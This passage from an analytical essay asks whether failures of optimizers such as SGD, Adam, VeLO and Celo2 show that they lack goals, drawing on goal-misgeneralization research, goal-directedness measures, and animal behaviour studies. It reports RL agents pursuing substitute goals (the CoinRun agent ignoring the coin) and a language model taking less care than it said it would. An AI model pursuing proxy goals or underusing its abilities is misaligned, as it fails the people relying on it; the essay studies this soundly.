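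### Gradient descent beyond its limit

SGD diverged in the steep bowl because its steps were too large for the curvature. It diverges when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature in the steepest direction, because the multiplier 1 − αc then falls below −1. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses a bowl with a curvature of 20 in one direction and 1 in the other, so the limit is 0.1. If the parameters start one unit from the minimum in each direction, the initial loss is 10.5.

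| Step size | Multiplier, steep direction | Multiplier, shallow direction | Loss after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | −0.8 | 0.91 | 0.013 |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | 0.89 | 14,700 |

The larger step size is slightly better in the shallow direction. The steep direction causes the whole failure, and the formula cannot use a smaller step there or shrink its steps when the loss rises.

Exceeding the curvature limit does less harm in real networks than in bowls, as Cai and colleagues found with language models. Cohen and colleagues trained several networks with gradient descent, using all the data at every step instead of random batches. The largest curvature usually rose during training until it reached the limit. In one run, the step size was 0.01, which allows a curvature of up to 200. Once the curvature reached that limit, the parameters began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction,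 farther each time, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. In a bowl, the swings would have grown forever, but in this run the loss came back down and kept falling, though unevenly, while the curvature hovered around the limit.

Gradient descent doesn't receive the loss, and its formula and step size were the same before and after the spike, so the correction must have come from how the shape of the network's loss changes as the parameters move. Someone who saw only the loss curve might wrongly conclude that the optimizer had responded to the spike and corrected its course, which was the first diagnostic question. A learned optimizer's recovery from a spike is therefore weak evidence of goal pursuit unless its own steps changed in response.

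### Adam's short memory

Adam can move steadily in the wrong direction on a simple problem. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) considers a single parameter x that must stay between −1 and 1. The loss changes from step to step, as it does when each step uses a different batch of data. In one version, the loss is 3x on every third step and −x on the other two. These losses add up to x over three steps, so the best value of x is −1.

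The gradients repeat in the order 3, −1, −1. SGD moves x by −3α, +α and +α, a net move of α in the right direction every three steps. Adam divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Suppose this average keeps only a tenth of its old value at each step, and Adam's other average, of the gradients themselves, is switched off. The large gradient immediately raises the average, so Adam divides that gradient by about 2.9. The average then falls quickly, so Adam divides the next two gradients by only about 1.3 and 1.04. As a result, x moves by −1.05α, +0.76α and +0.97α, which is 0.68α in the wrong direction every three steps, and it ends up at 1, the worst point in the range.

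All the gradients were accurate, and together they contained enough information to find the minimum. Reddi and colleagues' remedy, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest running average so far. Here it divides all three gradients by about 2.9, and x moves the right way again. If Adam were a learned optimizer, a defender of limited pursuit could say that it had been aiming at low loss but had too little memory. AMSGrad doesn't always work, though. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives simple examples in which AMSGrad and SGD settle at a local maximum of the loss.

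People normally use Adam with a much longer memory, but it can still fail in principle. Reddi and colleagues proved that for each of a wide range of settings, including the usual ones, there is a problem on which Adam fails. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) extends the result to every setting of Adam's two memories, and to AdamW and Muon.

Yet Adam trains most large models without trouble. In *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that Reddi and colleagues fix Adam's settings first and then construct a problem on which they fail, whereas engineers start with a problem and tune the settings to it. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a problem fixed in advance, suitable settings bring Adam to a point where the gradient is zero, or near such a point if the gradients are noisy. The settings that work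 depend on the problem, including how much data each step uses.

A learned optimizer is usually at a disadvantage to a hand-designed one like Adam, because meta-training fixes its parameters before a user picks the problem. VeLO's users can tune almost nothing except the announced run length. Celo2 has some of Adam's advantage, because its users choose the step size after they know the problem. This may explain some of the difference in how well VeLO and Celo2 hold up, and it has nothing to do with what either optimizer aims at.

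### Adam with moving targets

Reinforcement learning causes a different failure, because the targets change during training and the gradients can suddenly become much larger. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how Adam responds. Adam's average of past gradients adjusts within about ten steps, but its average of squared gradients takes about a thousand, so after a jump Adam divides an up-to-date number by an outdated, much smaller one. If the gradients had been constant for a long time and then became 100 times as large, the paper's formula gives a first step about 3.3 times the normal size and a twelfth step about 6.6 times.

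A longer memory of squared gradients would make this worse, although it helps on problems like the one with gradients of 3, −1 and −1. Memory of the gradients themselves has a similar trade-off. *Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) found that Adam does better than SGD when noise is the main difficulty, but SGD can do better when the target moves quickly, because Adam's averages are out of date.

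Ellis and colleagues' remedy is a one-line change. Adam counts its steps and uses the count early in a run to correct for averages that start at zero. They reset this count to zero whenever the target changed, but kept the averages. On a set of ten Atari games, this raised the typical score from 28.8% to 65.7% of human level. Clearing the averages as well gave only 23.5%.

VeLO showed the same pattern when Metz and colleagues continued a finished run. One possible reason is that VeLO keeps a record of the loss. Adam produces the pattern without such a record, so gradient averages are enough to cause it.

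I think most people would say these failures show hardly anything about whether SGD or Adam pursues low loss. Someone who thinks SGD pursues low loss will have in mind that it keeps heading downhill, and someone who disagrees will point to the formula. Neither has a reason to change their mind on learning that SGD diverges at a step size of 0.11. The same kinds of failure in a learned optimizer also can't settle on their own whether it pursues low loss.

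If SGD and Adam are just formulas, their failures confirm that systems without goals break down in this way. This supplies only one of the two probabilities that Bayes' rule requires. The other is how often a system with a goal would break down in the same conditions.

### Agents that go to the wrong place

Trained agents are a natural place to look for that second probability, because some of them fail in a way that looks purposeful. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on the video game CoinRun, where it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

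Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason. An agent that pursues a substitute goal can still score almost perfectly if situations that separate that goal from the intended one are rare enough in training. Similarly, no run in VeLO's meta-training separated "the clock has just started" from "the model is untrained".

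The CoinRun agent also suggests that a trained system may not have a single goal. It had one network for choosing actions and another for predicting future reward. The predictions were highest just in front of the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made this wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. The two networks had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

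### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues also wanted a formal way to tell a misdirected agent from one that just fails. They adapted a method from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, who had turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. It compares two explanations of a path through a grid of squares:

1. A *device* reacts to its immediate surroundings. A table gives its next move for each combination of what is in front of it and which way it last moved, and it sometimes departs from the table. The method averages the probability of the observed path over all such tables.
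2. An *agent* has a goal square. It makes the best move toward that square with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The method averages over all the possible goals and all values of ε from 0 to 1.
3. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

probability of an agent = P(path if agent) ÷ [P(path if agent) + P(path if device)]

Langosco and colleagues applied this to four kinds of path. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean the path is more probable under the explanation.

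| Path | −ln P(path if agent) | −ln P(path if device) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after starting somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The path to the wrong place is about 8 million times as probable if an agent produced it as if a device did, because the two numbers in its row differ by 15.9 and e^15.9 is about 8 million. The stuck path is about 14 times as probable if a device produced it as if an agent did. At first sight, this supports the argument from failure, since a system that breaks down completely turns out not to be an agent.

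But the researchers scripted these paths rather than recording them from trained agents. The path to the wrong place was the shortest route to the goal's old position. The stuck path took 50 steps in random directions, unless it crossed a memorized route, which it then followed to the end. Orseau and colleagues had already found that a completely random path had a probability of 0.08 of coming from an agent, so 0.0674 is unsurprising. The experiment shows that the calculation can recognize random movement, but not that a trained agent which gets stuck had no goal.

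There is a deeper problem with using this method on breakdowns. In these experiments, an "agent" knows the whole map and works out the best move from every square, and its only weakness is an occasional wrong move. Take a path of ten steps with exactly one best move out of four at each step. If all ten moves were the best ones for some goal, the probability of the path given that goal is 1/11, or about 0.09. If only five were, it is

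(1/11) × (1/252) × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.0000015

which is about 60,000 times smaller. (There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten moves are the good ones, and three wrong moves to choose from each time.) Most of the evidence that a stuck path did not come from an agent thus comes from the assumption that agents usually make the best move. This is very close to the third premise of the argument from failure, that a system with the goal would succeed in the new conditions. If we use the method to support that argument, we have assumed a good part of what we wanted to prove.

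The method tolerates some incompetence. It classed one of Orseau and colleagues' paths as an agent's even though the path took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. Their general theory also allows an agent to have an imperfect model of its surroundings. A fairer version for our purposes would include agents with wrong maps, poor eyesight or a bad sense of scale. But with enough such agents to choose from, we could explain almost any path as the pursuit of some goal.

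The choice of devices matters just as much. These devices have no information about their position in the grid, so they don't include a plain list of directions ("from this square go up, from that one go left"). A system that followed such a list to the usual place would look like an agent. Suppose we apply the same idea to gradient descent in the bowl with curvatures of 20 and 1, and count an update as a good move if it lowers the loss. Every update lowers the loss at a step size of 0.09 and raises it at 0.11. Gradient descent will probably come out as an agent at 0.09 and a device at 0.11 if its formula isn't among the devices. If the formula is included, it predicts every update exactly, so gradient descent comes out as a device at both step sizes.

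Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the observer and call the result a subjective probability. They also accept that a purely reactive system can be easier to describe by its goal. Their example is AlphaGo's move-choosing network, which could play Go well even without searching ahead. Saying "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than listing its weights. By the same reasoning, "it wants a low loss" might be a good summary of VeLO on familiar tasks. That summary is a bad guide to VeLO's behavior when the loss diverges, but it would also be a bad guide to an optimizer that pursued low loss incompetently, unless we added what that optimizer is bad at.

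Methods like this may also be unworkable outside toy examples. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested theirs only in small gridworlds, and Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether behavior can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, since there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent.

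### Goals out of reach

Failure is also a problem for other behavioral measures, for a related reason. MacDermott, Fox and Belardinelli (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system by how well we can predict its behavior if we assume it is optimizing a given quantity. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that this doesn't work when the system is unable to achieve the goal.

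Rajcic and Søgaard's main example is a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other, so a mouse desperately searching for cheese and one wandering at random are both behaving optimally, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives each a score of zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure is zero whenever a system can't affect the outcome, and it is reasonable to say that such a system isn't steering toward that outcome. But the mouse may still want cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Again, every choice leads to the same result, so the mouse's choices give no evidence of what it wanted.

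Learned optimizers can be in much the same position. A user might give Celo2 a step size so large that every update it could make would raise the loss by about the same amount. Celo2 can't shrink its steps, so the resulting divergence would not be evidence about whether its network was choosing directions to lower the loss. VeLO's divergence after the announced end of a run was more useful evidence, because VeLO could have taken much smaller steps.

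We could probably find out whether the mouse is seeking cheese by putting it in a different maze that contains some, or by seeing whether it sniffs around in places where it has found cheese before. The problem is judging the mouse by a single maze. Rajcic and Søgaard draw a stronger conclusion, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the answer always depends on how we describe the goal and the surroundings. I don't think the examples about unreachable goals are enough to support that conclusion, as Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say these "could easily be addressed".

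### Measuring ability separately

One way to address them is to find out what a system can do before asking whether it is trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities toward a given goal:

score = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result possible with the system's abilities − random result)

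In one of their tasks, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers separately tested how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only task, and used the errors to simulate how tall a tower it should manage. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the model's accuracy allowed 17 cm, and it actually built 16.5 cm, its score would be 0.75. (These numbers are illustrative.)

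The models, all from early 2025 or before, took fewer measurements when estimating heights was only part of a larger job. One of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. On another task, no model performed perfectly, but two scored very high on this measure because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. The measure can therefore distinguish failure due to lack of ability from failure due to lack of effort, at least for a system that understands what it has to do.

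The new instance of VeLO's accuracy fell from 79% on 250-step runs to 4%, the level of guessing, on 2,500-step runs. If we take its ability on the longer runs to be at least 79%, its score there on this measure is (4 − 4) ÷ (79 − 4), or zero.

Everitt and colleagues' assumptions are hard to satisfy for optimizers, though. One is that it is clear to the system how the smaller tasks fit together, since otherwise a low score may just reflect poor planning. An optimizer is given no information that a 2,500-step run could begin like a 250-step one. A high score also wouldn't show that an optimizer has a goal. Gradient descent with a fixed step size can do only one thing in any situation, so its actual result is always the best it can achieve, and it would get a perfect score even while diverging.

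### The wasp and the turtles

Selection has also shaped animals, and the best-known story about their failures seems to support the argument from failure. A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* brings a paralyzed cricket to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, inspects the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. According to the story, she will do this as often as the experimenter moves the cricket, which shows that her apparently thoughtful behavior was a mindless routine. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made the story famous, and people still use it to illustrate rigid behavior.

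In *The Sphex Story*, the philosopher Fred Keijzer (2013) traced the tale of the endlessly looping wasp back to the original observations and found them much less clear than the popular version. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre did report in the nineteenth century that one wasp repeated her inspection about forty times. But when he tried the experiment on another colony, the wasps gave up the inspection after two or three rounds and dragged the cricket straight in. Later studies also had mixed results. Some wasps do keep repeating the inspection, but the popular version leaves out the ones that stop.

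Before the correction, people treated one dramatic failure as typical of a whole group of animals and drew a conclusion from it about what kind of thing a wasp is. Some of the evidence on learned optimizers has a similar weakness. For example, the evidence that VeLO is unstable on an 8-billion-parameter language model comes from a single run.

Even the wasp that repeated herself forty times could be described either as stuck in a routine or as remarkably persistent in preparing the burrow despite constant interference. Psychologists sometimes measure human motivation by how long people keep working on an anagram that may have no solution. Everitt and colleagues ran into the same ambiguity when they counted how many measurements language models took, because some weaker models got caught in a loop and repeated the same output. Whether we see repetition as persistence or malfunction depends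 on whether we already believe the system has a goal.

Turtle hatchlings fail more uniformly. They come out of the sand at night and crawl toward the brightest part of the low horizon, which on a natural beach is usually the sea. On beaches backed by hotels and streetlights, many crawl inland instead and die. This is a clear case of distribution shift, since the cue worked for millions of years until people changed the conditions. It closely resembles what may have happened to VeLO when it took over a trained model with its clock at zero.

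The hatchling's fatal crawl fits two interpretations. One is that it was following a light, and "reaching the sea" describes only what evolution selected the behavior for. The other, in the spirit of Hill and colleagues' account of markers, is that it was trying to reach the sea, using the only sign it had. We would learn more from seeing what a hatchling does when the light conflicts with other signs, such as the slope of the beach or the sound of the waves.

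### Executing adaptations and having goals

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby describe organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but an animal doesn't calculate how to leave the most. It carries out the responses that helped its ancestors leave descendants in their surroundings, and continues to when those responses no longer help. People like sugar because it was once scarce and valuable, and they still like it where it is cheap and makes them ill.

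This looks like a description of a shaped heuristic, with evolution in place of meta-training, but people are adaptation-executers too, and they obviously have goals, because some adaptations are goals or produce them. Langosco and colleagues note that people tend to care more about things like food and love than about maximizing their number of descendants. They also cite work by Singh and others in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they learned to pursue a substitute. So evidence that a system executes what selection gave it does not rule out goals, although it makes it less likely that the goal is exactly what the process selected for. A learned optimizer's goal might more plausibly be something cruder than low loss, such as keeping the loss from rising.

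People also fail because of fixed cues. Someone who has moved house may drive to the old address after work because the first few turns are the same. On that drive, their behavior is no more flexible than the hatchling's. But when they see the old house, they realize the mistake, turn round and take a route they may never have driven before, so nobody concludes that they didn't want to get home.

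Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion. Most people get lost reading "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", but with time and a pencil they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse died. They knew the grammar but ran out of memory. The failure on its own looks the same as ignorance of the grammar, and it takes a second test, with the memory problem removed, to tell them apart. Updating VeLO once for every ten gradients was a test of this kind. It showed that VeLO had an ability that long runs had hidden, but it could not show what VeLO would use that ability for.

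Psychologists have a more direct test for this, called devaluation. In experiments by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in the early 1980s, rats learned to press a lever for food. The researchers then put the rats off the food by making them ill after they ate it away from the lever. When the rats later got the lever back, pressing it delivered nothing, so they couldn't learn from new results. Rats with moderate training pressed much less than before, apparently because they had been pressing to get the food and no longer wanted it. Rats that had trained for much longer kept pressing. Everitt and colleagues describe goal-directed behavior as dependent on the value of its outcome, and habits as relatively insensitive to it.

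Before the test, the two groups of rats behaved the same way and got the same food. The same kind of animal can press a lever to get food at one stage and out of habit at another, so it would be a mistake to ask whether rats follow heuristics or pursue goals. Similarly, a learned optimizer might respond to the loss in a goal-directed way in the middle of a run, while its final decay is pure habit.

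The test is hard to apply to today's learned optimizers, because engineers can't intervene mid-run to weaken whatever preference VeLO may have for a low loss without changing VeLO itself. An optimizer that took a target loss as an input would be easier to test. Engineers could meta-train it to bring the loss to whatever value they specified, then change the target from, say, 0.5 to 0.8 partway through an unfamiliar kind of run. If it raised the loss to 0.8 and held it there, by steps that meta-training had never rewarded in that situation, the case that it was aiming at something would be much stronger. If it kept lowering the loss as usual, it would be behaving like the rats that kept pressing.
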